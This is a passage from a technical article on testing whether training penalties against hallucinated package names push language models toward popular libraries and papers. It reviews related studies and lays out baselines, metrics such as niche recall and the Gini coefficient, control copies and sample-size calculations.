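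The follow-up sorted its real names into ten levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, and compared each level with the invented names. This gave 48 series, one for each of twelve models in each of four categories. In 27 of them, the more obscure the real names were, the harder they were to tell from invented ones. The other 21 were roughly flat. The pattern was strongest in models trained heavily on Polish, and model size alone didn't explain it. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another.

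Brzezinka also raised the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B directly, and refusals fell to zero for both obscure real athletes and invented ones. This shows that a single internal signal can control refusals for both kinds of name. Some similarity was inevitable, though, because Brzezinka had derived the signal by contrasting famous athletes with the other two groups combined.

### Whether fewer errors mean less variety

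A penalty for inventing names might also narrow a model's answers indirectly. If the parts of the network that produce false names also help produce unusual real ones, weakening those parts would reduce both.

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers disabled small components of each network one at a time, replacing the component's output with its average, and measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They then disabled each of the ten components that mattered most for the stories while the model answered factual questions. Disabling several of the ten raised accuracy, by far more than disabling any of 200 randomly chosen components typically did. Answer length barely changed, so shorter answers don't explain the gains. The paper shows gains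 only for the components that had a larger effect than the random ones, so the result applies to only some of the components that support storytelling.

In a second experiment, they found a direction in each model's activations that distinguishes creative stories from plain ones. Pushing the models away from creativity raised accuracy on trivia questions from 50.2% to 54.2% in one model and from 45.0% to 50.0% in the other. Pushing toward creativity lowered it to 44.0% and 33.8%. (The comparison with random components belongs to the first experiment, not to these figures.)

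Most of the errors that Glazer and colleagues corrected, however, were not invented names. Asked which actress was born Lucille LeSueur, Qwen answered Bette Davis, but with one component disabled it correctly answered Joan Crawford. Both actresses are real and famous, so a penalty for naming things that don't exist would not have applied to Bette Davis, just as it does not apply to NumPy.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, found no single trade-off between reducing hallucination and preserving creativity. They tested three existing methods for reducing false statements on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For programming problems, they measured the share of a solution's techniques that appeared in no human solution. For stories, they measured how varied the wording was.

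- Chain of Verification has a model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and revise. It generally raised variety, by 2% to 4% in two mid-sized models and up to 12.5% in the smallest one on programming, and by about 2% to 8% on stories.
- DoLa subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer of the network from those of a later one. It mostly lowered variety, by up to about 2.5% on programming and about 8% on stories.
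- Retrieval, which they tried only on programming, moved variety by between −5% and +3% with no clear pattern. The documents it returned were often a poor match for the problems, which may be why.

The two studies are compatible. Glazer and colleagues show that one way of improving accuracy reduces creativity, and Banerjee and colleagues show that others need not. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa reduces creativity because it subtracts layers that support original answers. All of these methods act while the model is in use and leave its weights unchanged, so testing them is no substitute for testing training with a penalty.

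Neither study measured the popularity of anything the models named. A surprising story can be full of famous people, and a program can use an unusual technique with only a common library such as NumPy. At most, these results are a reason to measure variety alongside accuracy, and they can't replace a direct test on names.

### Running the check

The developer first divides a popularity ranking, such as PyPI downloads, into perhaps five or ten bands. The developer then gives the model many requests, looks up every package it names, and sorts the names into one group for invented names and one for each band of real names. About 100 names in each group is a reasonable target.

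Invented names that the model wrote itself are better than ones a researcher made up, because they are the names the penalty will act on. They are probably also harder to spot. In *PhantomBench*, models treated invented concepts as real slightly more often when the concepts closely resembled real ones. The real names should also come from the model's own answers. Otherwise, the lists will differ in how readily the model writes the names, as well as in whether the names exist. If the model names too few packages in the lowest bands, the developer can add some from the registry and report them separately.

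The lists of invented and obscure real names should match in subject, length and naming habits, such as starting with "py". A classifier given only the letters can then measure how much the spelling still differs between the lists.

Each name gets three scores:

1. The probability that the model answers yes when asked whether the package exists.
2. How often the model describes the package as real when asked what it does.
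3. The output of a probe that reads the activations just after the model has written the name in an answer. The developer trains the probe and chooses the layer on half of the names, then tests it on the other half.

For each score, the developer compares the invented names with the real names in each band and calculates the AUROC. With 100 invented and 100 real names, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.07. The probe's margin is wider because only half the names are left for testing.

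An AUROC of 0.82 sounds respectable, but it can mean heavy losses. Suppose the scores of both lists follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets a cutoff that rejects 90% of the invented names. The share of real names that fall below the same cutoff is

$$\Phi\!\left(1.28 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and 1.28 is the point with 90% below it.

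| AUROC | Real names rejected along with 90% of invented ones |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5% |
| 0.91 | 27% |
| 0.82 | 49% |
| 0.70 | 71% |
| 0.50 | 90% |

The bottom row is Case B, and an AUROC of 1 would be Case A. The rows for 0.70 to 0.91 cover the range Brzezinka found for distinguishing obscure athletes from invented ones.

Any popularity shift depends mostly on how the AUROC changes from band to band. If it is 0.98 for the most downloaded packages and 0.70 for the least, a penalty that relied on this signal to remove 90% of inventions would also remove about 5% of the popular names and 71% of the niche ones. If it is 0.82 in every band, the penalty would still remove many real names, but relying on this signal would not favor popular ones.

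The three scores can also disagree. If the probe separates the lists and the answers don't, the model has information that it isn't using, and training might teach it to use that information. The Bielik models' activations separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, yet in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once. A good probe score means that a penalty could spare niche names, but only comparing the model before and after training can show whether it did.

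Packages published after the model's training data ends need their own band. The model can only guess their names, so they will tend to score like invented names, no matter how well the model distinguishes older real names from invented ones.

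## Recording the preference for popular items before the penalty

Language models favor well-known items for reasons unrelated to any penalty for inventing names, so a developer who wants to detect a shift toward popular items has to record the preference in the same model before applying the penalty.

In Case B, niche names received 0.29 less reward on average than popular ones. The results would be the same if nobody penalized invented names but the people scoring the answers gave popular names 0.29 more because they recognized them. The niche share of real names would again fall from 32.0% to 20.9%, and invented names would still fall to 8.9% of answers. Because the arithmetic is identical, no test of the finished model could show which reward produced it.

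### Libraries and languages

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that needed an external library but didn't name one. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. All eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The models used pandas, a library for handling tables, in 58% of tasks. They never used Polars, a newer library that does similar work and was gaining stars twice as fast on the code-hosting site GitHub.

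A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so an answer that uses NumPy isn't necessarily worse. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, about as many as the 34 used across all the reference solutions. Twist and colleagues consider this a lack of diversity because they compare it with the more than 7,000 libraries that had passed 100,000 downloads.

The language results are harder to explain away, because the researchers asked for the initial code of five projects they considered poorly suited to Python, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. When the researchers asked the models to list the best languages for each project, the top recommendation was the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A developer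 who records the baseline by asking "Which library is best?" could therefore get a very different answer from one who asks for code.

Choosing popular tools may be reasonable if models write better code with them. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), Gu, Liang and colleagues tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, solved 79.8% in Python on the first attempt. Its score fell sharply only in the two rarest languages, Erlang (24.3%) and Racket (20.8%). It solved more puzzles in Go (76.8%) and Rust (71.2%) than in C (67.8%), although C is more popular than both.

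Gu and colleagues found a similar gap for frameworks, the ready-made structures on which programmers build applications. They had three coding assistants try to build 17 applications with each of six combinations of frameworks. The assistants usually succeeded within one to three attempts with established combinations such as React and Express, but often needed more than five attempts, or failed altogether, with newer ones such as SolidJS and Actix.

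Gu and colleagues also conclude that the assistants favor mainstream tools, but their prompts specified the language or framework. Their figures measure how well the assistants used the tools they were given, while Twist and colleagues measured which tools the models chose. Neither study shows whether models choose popular tools because they are better at using them.

How well the model can use a tool affects what counts as popularity bias, because a tool it uses badly may suit the request less well. Suppose an assistant writes working code with NumPy and broken code with segyio. A geophysicist who wants a finished program may be better off with the NumPy version, while one who plans to write the code needs to hear about segyio. The developer should decide which kind of user the baseline represents before counting anything.

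### Products from the model's own maker

A model may also favor a product because of who made the model. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files online, that services from several companies could handle. It compared ten models whose makers sell such services, or have close ties to a company that does, with three control models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

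Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google services 18.8 percentage points more often than the controls did. Six of the ten models significantly favored their own side, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite significantly avoided theirs, by 4.5 and 13.8 points. When the researchers tested seven of the models as agents building ten-file projects, all seven favored their own side, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 39.2 points.

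A model's preference for its developer's services can make its answers more or less popular. Amazon's Nova Pro favored Amazon's services, which the controls already chose about a quarter of the time. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM's services 3.2% of the time, against about 0.2% for the controls, so it favored a niche item by the standard of what other models choose.

The same model before the penalty is a better baseline for popularity than control models, which are useful for isolating loyalty to a maker. All three control models gave IBM and Alibaba less than 1% of their choices, so they share whatever makes models favor the biggest providers. Subtracting their choices would also subtract the preference that a developer wants to measure.

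The wording of the prompt also has to stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for Google was 30.9 points when the prompt only described the task, and indistinguishable from zero when it listed the available providers. The same change raised Nova Pro's preference for Amazon from 4.9 points to 16.8. If a developer changed the prompts between the two measurements, differences of this size could obscure the effect of a penalty.

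### Why citation studies disagree

Most studies find that models recommend highly cited papers, but one found that the recommended papers had fewer citations than expected. The studies compared the recommendations with different baselines.

Suppose the typical paper in a field has 20 citations, the typical entry in a reference list has 300, and the typical paper among the field's fifty most famous has 20,000. If a model's typical recommendation has 1,500, that is 75 times as many as the typical paper and five times as many as the typical reference, but less than a tenth as many as the typical paper in the famous fifty. A researcher could report a strong preference for famous papers or a neglect of them, depending on which group they compared the recommendations with.

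In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the references in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to supply them. About 64% of the references it suggested existed. These had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the papers' own references, and the gap persisted after the researchers accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

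Some of this gap may come from counting only suggestions that exist. When GPT-4 invented a reference, the human reference it replaced tended to be less cited, so excluding inventions removes many of the places where an obscure paper belonged. The same happens in the worked example, where niche names initially make up 40% of attempts but only 32% of real names. If training taught the model to get those names right, the niche share of real names would rise toward 40% even though the model was attempting the same mix. A baseline should therefore record the popularity of the real names and, where possible, what the invented names were standing in for.

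A larger study by the same group addressed this problem. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers from many fields. For each paper, they compared the suggestions that existed with an equal number of the paper's own most cited references. The model's suggestions still had more citations. About 90% were among the top 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for human references. This is good evidence of a preference for highly cited papers beyond what failed attempts at citing obscure ones would produce. The suggestions were also about as close in subject to the citing papers as the human references were, so the model wasn't just listing famous papers regardless of topic.

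*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used a much lower baseline, the typical paper in each field. Across ten models, the median citation count of confirmed references ranged from 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those fields. People also cite well-known papers more than typical ones, so this gap alone doesn't show that models favor them more than people do. The preference was weakest in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, the two models that invented the most references. This fits the idea that models that invent less tend to name more famous things, but these models differ in many other ways, and nobody varied a penalty for inventing references.

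*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the conflicting result. The researchers asked three models for 50 real papers in each of four areas of AI, and compared the answers with lists of "important" papers. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the important ones. But the researchers had chosen the important papers partly by citation count, so the recommended papers could hardly have had more. The abstract says that models tend to recommend papers with more citations, while the results reject that hypothesis. Both can be true if the abstract means more citations than ordinary papers have, as the conclusion says.

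Tian and colleagues also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false. An existence penalty that used this rule would punish the model for recommending obscure real papers exactly as if it had invented them. The model would then shift toward popular papers because of the faulty check, even if it could perfectly distinguish real papers from invented ones.

An even split between all the options isn't a fair standard either. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of library choice, rejects it because candidate libraries are rarely all equally suitable. For the geophysicist's request, a model that split its recommendations evenly between NumPy and segyio would still recommend the wrong library half the time.

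### Preferences among papers that all exist

Models also keep choosing the same items when every option is real and shown to them. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 120 real papers on one machine-learning topic, each with 50 to 500 citations. For each request, the researchers showed a model 30 of the papers at random and let it cite at most ten. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but the researchers hid the citation counts and venues, made up the author names and shuffled the years.

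If the models had chosen at random, the 12 most cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. Those papers actually received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. The eleven models came from three companies, but they mostly favored the same papers. Eight experts who did 53 of the same tasks spread their choices almost exactly as evenly as chance would predict. However, one person did 41 of those tasks, so the experts may not represent their field.

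These results show concentration but not necessarily popularity bias, because the models' favorites may not be the most cited papers in the real world. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned which papers the field cites or share a preference for certain kinds of titles and abstracts. In either case, an existence penalty isn't needed to explain the result, since every candidate was real and invented references were at most 1.2% of a model's citations on average.

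Without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from chance. So if a penalty makes a model give shorter lists, for example three libraries instead of eight, a preference it already had may become visible only after the penalty and look like an effect of it. Asking for the same number of names before and after the penalty avoids this.

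### Separating three sources of the preference

At least three things could make a model favor popular items before any existence penalty is applied: how often names appear in pretraining text, how well the model works with each tool, and later training that rewards typical answers. These can act together, and telling them apart requires different comparisons.

**Frequency in the pretraining text** affects how well a model can reproduce a name. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and used citation counts as a rough stand-in for how often each paper appears in the training text. For references to real papers, the similarity between the model's version and the true record correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. In the fitted line, similarity rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in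 citations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced records almost word for word.

Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 were invented. A check that required every detail to be correct would reject 85, while one that accepted any recognizable paper would reject only the 17 invented ones. The stricter check would probably reject less cited papers most often, since the model gets more of their details wrong. Niimi measured the accuracy of the references, not the model's choice of papers, but frequency plausibly affects both.

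A developer can see how much of the preference comes from pretraining by testing the base model, the checkpoint saved after pretraining and before any other training. Base models continue text instead of answering requests, so the test could be an unfinished program or reference list. If the base model already favors NumPy as strongly as the finished model does, later training isn't needed to explain the preference. A developer with access to the training text can also look for libraries that are mentioned often but now rarely downloaded, or the reverse. If the model's choices follow mentions more closely than downloads, frequency in the training text is the more likely cause.

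To test whether **better performance with familiar tools** explains the model's choices, the developer first lets the model pick a library, as Twist and colleagues did. The developer then assigns each candidate library in turn and records how often the code works, as Gu and colleagues did for languages. If the model still picks NumPy on tasks where it does equally well with a specialist library, performance doesn't explain the choice.

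The relevant checkpoints are those just before and just after reinforcement learning on test results. This training could increase the use of popular tools simply because programs that use them pass more often. If so, the increase should be largest on tasks where assigning the popular tool raised the pass rate most. The developer must first install all the candidate libraries on the testing machine.

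General preference training could favor typical answers if the people or models judging them reward familiarity. Python dominates the models' answers far more than it has historically dominated GitHub, so Twist and colleagues suspect that developers either include extra Python in the training data or encourage its use in later training. They did not test either explanation.

A developer can test whether the judge prefers popular items by writing pairs of equally correct answers that differ mainly in whether they use a popular or a niche library. If the judge consistently scores the popular one higher, training on its scores will push the model the same way. The developer can measure this shift by comparing the checkpoints from before and after preference training. However, if the training pairs already include answers rejected for invented names, this stage also penalizes invention. To separate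 the two effects, the developer would have to repeat the stage without those pairs.

The baseline for measuring the penalty's effect is the last checkpoint before the penalty begins. Suppose a model gives popular names for 50% of a fixed set of requests after pretraining, 66% after preference training, and 70% after a separate stage that penalizes invented names. Using the pretrained model as the baseline would attribute a 20-point rise to the penalty, although only 4 of those points were added during the penalty stage.

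## Testing whether the penalty itself causes a shift

Even those 4 points may not all be due to the penalty, because any further training can change which names a model gives. To isolate the penalty's effect, a developer has to train copies of the same checkpoint with and without it, then compare their answers to requests whose best answers the developer already knows.

Nobody appears to have done this, but two studies from 2026 came close.

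### The nearest existing experiments

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Their training objective has three parts. One makes the real packages that the model already named more likely, one makes invented packages less likely, and one limits drift from the original model. They then removed the parts one at a time. Without the part that reinforces real packages, only the penalties on invented packages and on drift remain, much as in the worked example.

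Trained that way, the models largely stopped naming packages. On average, 15% of their answers contained at least one real package, compared with 82% under the full method, and Qwen3-8B named none. This looks more like abstention than a shift toward popular packages, but Liu and colleagues did not report which packages the other two models still named.

The adaptive unlearning study by Spracklen and colleagues also tested a version of its method that only suppresses invented names and anchors the rest of the text. In the larger of their two models, this version cut inventions from 27.75% to 7.11%, almost as far as the full method. The researchers measured drift and coding ability, but not the popularity of the packages. Their test prompts were also rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the study could not have shown what happened to packages for other tasks. Their code is public, so another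 team could rerun the suppression-only version on a broader set of requests and look up download counts for every package it names.

### Choosing the requests

The test set needs requests that a popular package serves best, such as multiplying matrices (NumPy); requests that a niche package serves best, such as reading SEG-Y files (segyio); and requests that no package serves, such as reading a file format the developer made up.

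Requests with popular answers act as a control. If training makes the model worse in general, its answers to these requests should get worse too, whereas a shift toward popular choices should hurt only its answers to requests that call for niche names.

Requests for things that don't exist show what a model does instead of inventing a name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave a coding model ten prompts that asked for made-up packages by name. In six cases, the model used real packages instead, such as pdfplumber and networkx. Those may have been good choices, so these substitutions aren't evidence of popularity bias unless a less popular package would have suited the task better.

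Before seeing any model's answers, someone who knows the field should list every package that would do the job well for each niche request. They should also run each package on a small example, such as a SEG-Y file whose headers they already know. If a popular package does the job equally well, the request belongs with the popular requests. Each request should describe the task without naming a library, because naming one leaves the model less to choose. More than half of the 20 prompts that Spracklen and colleagues trained on name at least one library, such as TensorFlow or pandas.

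Developers can't detect whether a model has stopped naming less popular packages with a test set written from a list of top packages. Suppose a penalty stopped a model from naming anything outside PyPI's 5,000 most downloaded packages. If every test prompt came from the description of a top-5,000 package, the model would lose no correct answers, and it might score better because it had fewer wrong names to choose from. Liu and colleagues drew their prompts from a set based on descriptions of popular packages, so their test would probably have missed such a loss even if they had counted downloads.

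Drawing packages at random from the whole registry has the opposite problem of selecting mostly little-used packages, because Python package use is heavily skewed toward a few libraries (*Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection*, 2025). Registries also contain packages that do nothing useful. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, checked names against PyPI and npm and found a registered package called "both" whose description is an error message, and one called "binaries" with no published versions. A better method is to draw equal numbers of packages from several bands of the download ranking, discard those that don't work, and write one request for each of the rest. Packages that answer test requests should not also answer training requests, or the model could score well by memorizing them.

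### Fixing the registry and the ranking

Before training, the developer should save the registry and a download ranking on the same date, and use them for every copy of the model. Otherwise, a name that counts as invented for the first copy might count as real for the last because someone registered it in between.

A single failed lookup is weak evidence that a package doesn't exist. Churilov checked each name in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if all the checks agreed. Names with conflicting or failed checks were classed as "unknown". Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time the model gave its name. A penalty could follow the same rule and exempt unknown names.

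A Python package's import name can differ from the name used to install it. For example, programmers write "import PIL" to use the package that PyPI lists as pillow. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) handles this with a public table of 1,157 widely used packages whose two names differ. Obscure packages are less likely to be in such a table, so a checker that relies on it could mark correct niche imports as invented while accepting popular ones. Training on those errors would itself push the model toward popular packages. Asking the model for the install name, instead of reading its import statements, avoids most of the problem.

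A name that exists may also belong to the wrong package. Schipper looked up four names that Raj and Sahu had given as examples of model errors, and all four were on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is tabula-py, while tabula is an unrelated text formatter last released in 2012. The existence penalty would not apply to this answer, and a count of obscure real packages would wrongly include it as a correct choice of a less popular package. Checking each answer against the list of acceptable packages for that request prevents this error.

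Downloads are a convenient measure of popularity, but they include automatic installations, such as when one package requires another. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) instead uses GitHub forks (copies), stars and dependent projects. Repeating the analysis with one of these would show whether the result depends on how popularity is measured.

### What to measure

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, spread over ten packages, before and after training. The packages are in order of downloads, with the most popular first:

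| Download rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After | 45 | 25 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage, the share of the catalog recommended at least once, falls from 10/10 to 7/10. If each of the 100 recommendations is the first name in a separate answer, the number of *distinct first choices* (different packages named first in at least one answer) also falls from 10 to 7.

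The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequally the recommendations are spread. With the n packages sorted from least to most recommended, and c_j recommendations for the j-th, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) defines it as

$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j - n - 1)\,c_j}{n \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j}$$

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when every package has the same count. With ten packages, its maximum is 0.9, when all the counts belong to one package. Before training, the counts in ascending order are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 30, and their weights rise in steps of 2 from −9 to 9. The weighted sum is 464. Dividing by the number of packages times the total count gives G = 464/(10 × 100) = 0.464. After training, the weighted sum is 678 and G = 0.678.

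The Gini coefficient must be calculated over all the packages, including those with no recommendations. If training left four packages with 25 recommendations each and the other six with none, the coefficient would be 0.6 across all ten but 0 across the four. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) measures inequality only among the items a system reaches, so it reports coverage separately. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which repeatedly asks models to recommend brands, reports that prompts framed for women produced fewer brands but spread the recommendations over them more evenly. The system would have seemed roughly fair from the Gini coefficient alone but severely biased from the number of brands alone.

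A workable catalog consists of every acceptable answer plus every real package that any copy of the model names. Using all of PyPI wouldn't work either, because even 1,000 recommendations for 1,000 different packages would cover less than 1% of it and give a Gini coefficient above 0.99.

Neither measure depends on downloads, so detecting a popularity shift requires other measures. *Average popularity* is the mean, over all recommendations, of the logarithm of the package's downloads. The logarithm keeps a few heavily downloaded packages like NumPy from dominating the result. Average download rank is a simpler version, and in the example it moves from 3.18 to 2.11, toward the most popular package. The median rank barely moves, from 2.5 to 2, although three packages have disappeared.

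If the five least downloaded packages count as niche, the *niche share* falls from 17% to 3%. *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (2026) instead counts as niche every item outside the smallest set of popular items that accounts for 80% of past interactions. Its recommender's niche share fell in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the recommendations moved toward items of middling popularity rather than the most popular ones, which is why results for the middle of the ranking also matter.

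None of these metrics measures the quality of the answers. Woo, Garakani and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Diverse and Novel Recommendations*, asked Llama 3 to recommend films without training it for the task. Its recommendations covered 98% of the catalog, compared with 68% for a conventional recommender. But its top ten included the film the user watched next only 0.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the conventional recommender. The researchers had Llama 3 choose from randomly drawn lists of films, which probably explains its wide coverage.

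The main measure should therefore be *niche recall*, which is the share of niche requests for which the model names an acceptable package:

$$\text{niche recall} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the answer to } q \text{ names a package in } A_q\big]$$

Q is the set of niche requests, A_q is the list of acceptable packages for request q, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The number of requests stays the same however often the model invents names or abstains, whereas the denominator of niche share changes with the number of real names the model gives.

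Measures of spread should count only real names. *EchoTrace* (2026) suggests that invented items may make a recommender look more diverse than it is. If the model in the example had also given 14 different invented names before training and none after, a count that included them would show a fall from 24 names to 7, instead of from 10 to 7.

### Training the copies

Each copy starts from the same checkpoint and sees the same training requests. This follows Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, who started every version of a recommender from one checkpoint, ran each reinforcement learning version three times and included a version with random rewards. For an existence penalty, the rewards could be:

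| Copy | Invented name | Real but unsuitable | Real and suitable | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | no training | no training | no training | no training |
| Random reward | shuffled | shuffled | shuffled | shuffled |
| Relevance alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty alone | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty with a price for abstaining | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Penalty and relevance | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

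With the penalty alone, abstaining scores as well as giving a real name. If abstaining instead loses 0.25, giving a name scores better on average only when the name has more than a 75% chance of being real, the same threshold as λ = 3 in the earlier calculation. Comparing the two copies shows how much of the effect depends on letting the model abstain without losing any score.

The random copy is necessary because reinforcement learning can change a model even when the rewards carry no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that training on random rewards, with a common limit on the size of each update, mainly changes how spread out the model's probabilities are. That change could reduce coverage even without a penalty. It doesn't always do so, since the random reward in Li and colleagues' first setting left the number of distinct first choices almost unchanged, at 1,313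 against 1,317.

A good random reward takes the scores that the penalty would give to a group of answers and shuffles them among those answers. This matters because of how GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, uses rewards. It samples several answers to a request and, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out, converts each reward r into

$$\frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

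with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. If one of 16 answers contains an invented name, that answer gets about −3.9 and the other 15 get about +0.26 each, whether they recommend NumPy or segyio. If all 16 are real, there is nothing to learn. The penalty therefore acts only on requests that tempt the model to invent, and shuffling its scores keeps the random copy's training on the same kind of request.

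Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the penalty when the penalty is the only reward, so a penalty of 10 has exactly the same effect as a penalty of 1. When relevance also varies within the group, the standard deviation usually grows and the same penalty has less effect. The "penalty and relevance" copy would then differ from the "penalty alone" copy in both its relevance reward and the strength of its penalty. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it suits this test better.

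### Keeping answer length and drift equal

Djire and colleagues found that eight small models named, on average, from about 1 to 12 packages per prompt. A model that names twelve packages has more chances to include the right one, so a fall in niche recall could reflect shorter answers. The developer should ask every copy for three names in order of preference and let it leave a place empty when its confidence is low. Scoring the first name and the full list separately then shows how much niche recall is lost because the lists are shorter.

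Heavier training may also make a model lose more niche names, whatever the reward. This complicates even Spracklen and colleagues' comparison of their full method with the suppression-only version. For the smaller model, the full method used five times the learning rate and ran for longer, so some of its advantage may come from heavier training. On package requests, the KL divergence from the original model was 1.42 with the full method and 0.83 with the suppression-only version.

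To deal with this, the developer can save checkpoints throughout training and compare copies that have drifted equally far. The developer has to measure drift on package requests, because the model trained with Spracklen and colleagues' full method drifted about 18 times as far on those as on ordinary code, where the change would have looked negligible.

The random copy may never drift as far as the others, because its rewards don't push consistently in one direction. The developer can then match it only by the number of training steps. But if the relevance copy drifts as far as the penalty copy without losing niche recall, drift alone doesn't explain the penalty copy's loss.

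### Calculating the effect and the sample size

The estimated effect of the penalty is the niche recall of the "penalty alone" copy minus that of the random copy. The starting value cancels out because all copies start from the same model. If niche recall is 40% in the untouched model, 39% after random rewards and 30% after the penalty, the estimated effect is −9 percentage points rather than −10, because recall also fell by 1 point with random rewards.

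Subtracting the result for "relevance alone" from the result for "penalty and relevance" gives a second estimate. If niche recall is 52% with relevance alone and 51% with both, the penalty lowers it by only 1 point when the model is also rewarded for suitable answers. The relevance reward already discourages inventions, because an invented package is never suitable, so this comparison measures only what an explicit penalty adds.

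Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of requests needed to compare two models on the same questions:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The first bracket is about 7.85 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. ω² measures how much the true difference between the copies varies from request to request, and σ² measures how much a copy's answers to the same request vary. K is the number of answers per request.

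As a rough guess, suppose each copy's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the niche requests, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two copies. Then ω² is 1/12 and each σ² is 1/6. (Miller gets 1/9 for ω² from the same assumptions, which is an arithmetic slip.) With three training runs per copy and two answers from each run, K is 6. To detect a 5-point fall in niche recall, the test needs

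$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (1/12 + 1/36 + 1/36)}{0.05^2} \approx 436$$

niche requests. A 10-point fall needs only about 109. With a single answer per request, detecting a 5-point fall would take about 1,308. A small pilot would give better values for the variances than these guesses.

Six rewordings of the SEG-Y request aren't six independent requests. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats all the rewordings of a question as one unit. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the calculated margin of error three times too small.

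The formula also leaves out differences between training runs. If niche recall has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, three runs per copy would give only about a 54% chance of detecting a 5-point fall with 436 requests. This part of the uncertainty shrinks with more training runs but not with more requests.

With six copies and seven or eight measures, some differences will look significant by chance. The developer should name one main comparison in advance, such as niche recall under "penalty alone" against the random copy, and correct the others for multiple testing. Software such as *evalci* (2026) makes this correction automatically. Churilov fixed the plan for the live registry checks before running any of them and kept a dated log of 20 later changes, so readers can see which decisions came before the results.

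### Checking the test itself

Before any training, the developer can sample the model twice and compare the two sets of answers as if they came from different copies. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much of any later difference could be noise. Kaplan calls this a null test.

Kaplan also trains models on known amounts of harmful advice to find out how large a change must be for the method to detect it. A developer could do the same here by fine-tuning several copies of the model on answers in which a popular package replaces the right niche one in 0%, 25% or 50% of cases. If the test misses these deliberate shifts, finding no shift after the penalty would be only weak evidence that the penalty doesn't cause one.

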